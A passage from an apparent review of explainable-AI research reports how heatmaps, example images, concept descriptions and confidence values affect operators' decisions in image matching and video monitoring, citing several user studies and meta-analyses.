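The extra details did not significantly change response time, which averaged 3.7 seconds with them and 3.8 seconds without. Participants wrongly ignored relevant alerts more often when they had the details, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have compared the listed colours with the description of the missing person and looked less carefully at the photograph. All eight participants still preferred the version with details.

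Eight people are too few to rule out a useful benefit or to establish a harm. The researchers also wrote the details by hand, so these were not explanations of a real detector's output. The experiment still gives a reason not to choose a display by asking operators which one they like.

Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, used TraffickCam, a real investigative tool that helps analysts combat human trafficking by identifying the hotel room in a photograph. It ranks pictures from a large database by their similarity to the photograph, and the analyst decides which one shows the same hotel. One group of participants could open a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the similarity between two pictures.

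The heatmap can expose a poor match. In one example, it marks the decorative scarves on two hotel beds, and a closer look shows that their stripes differ. But participants with access to heatmaps did not identify hotels significantly better. Answers scored 1 if the correct hotel came first in a participant's list, 0.5 if it came second, and 0 if it was missing. On the harder photographs, the average score was 0.69 with heatmaps available and 0.63 without. Time and overall confidence did not differ significantly either.

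Participants who knew more about how image search works performed better but opened the heatmaps about half as often. Among these participants, those with heatmaps were less confident than those without, although they performed no worse. Several said they formed an opinion first and then used the heatmap to check it. That is a sensible way to use an explanation, but it makes the heatmap unlikely to change their answer.

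The result does not rule out a modest benefit. The analysis included 45 people recruited on a university campus, not trained analysts, and each worked on only four photographs. Wazzan and colleagues also excluded seven people who never opened a heatmap. That makes sense for studying the effect of using heatmaps, but a control room that installs an optional heatmap would have to count the operators who ignore it.

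### Examples, reasons and confidence values

A map shows where something is, so an operator who already sees a man at the fence may learn more from another kind of explanation. Müller found 25 studies that compared ordinary attribution maps with extended versions or with other explanations. The ordinary maps did worse in 19 of them.

In several studies, seeing similar images helped people classify an image or detect a bias more than a map did. For a fixed camera, a system could show the current clip next to the most similar normal clip from the same place. An operator could then see, for example, that there is usually no van on the pavement. The faultless board in the Siemens experiment served a similar purpose, but both groups had it, so the experiment did not measure how much it helped.

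Cau and colleagues found that maps led to more accurate decisions than examples when the model was wrong but certain. This case matters to an operator because she can't tell from a high score that the detector has made a mistake. An example can also mislead if the system chooses it using the same faulty features that produced the score.

Explanations that combine a location with a description did better than maps alone in all the studies of this kind that Müller reviews. Some of these explanations added pictures of similar features, and others listed the concepts the model had detected. EVAL's panel, which states the object, direction and speed, is a comparable explanation for video, though Singh and colleagues did not test it with operators. A description such as "person, moving against the usual direction" would let an operator check whether the detector has recognised the object and whether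 the movement is really unusual.

Haag found no such advantage for any type of explanation. Compared with AI alone, the effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different answer. These effects did not differ significantly from each other.

The two reviews can both be right. Müller counted direct comparisons on the same images, including maps with added information, whereas Haag compared average effects across studies with different tasks and kinds of data. Direct comparisons are better at detecting a difference on one task, but Haag's pooled result is a reason not to assume that the same type of explanation will work best on every task.

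Confidence values, unlike maps, show how likely the model is to be right. Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more with uncertain predictions and less with confident ones, the opposite of the desired effect. Confidence values did help people match their agreement to the model's certainty. In some studies, adding a map to a confidence value improved decisions further, but in others it made no difference or made them worse.

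Confidence values don't explain a model's behaviour, though. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, half of the participants saw the network's scores for the example photographs, but seeing them did not significantly improve their predictions for new photographs. An operator may therefore be unable to predict which events the detector will miss, even if its confidence values are reliable.

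The way a system draws a map can also change how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that either show or hide each pixel, and asked whether the maps fitted the objects in the pictures. The choice of display affected the answers. People were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little.

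A designer could therefore make a detector look better at locating events by drawing larger highlights. Operators might approve, even though they would have to search more of the picture within each highlight.
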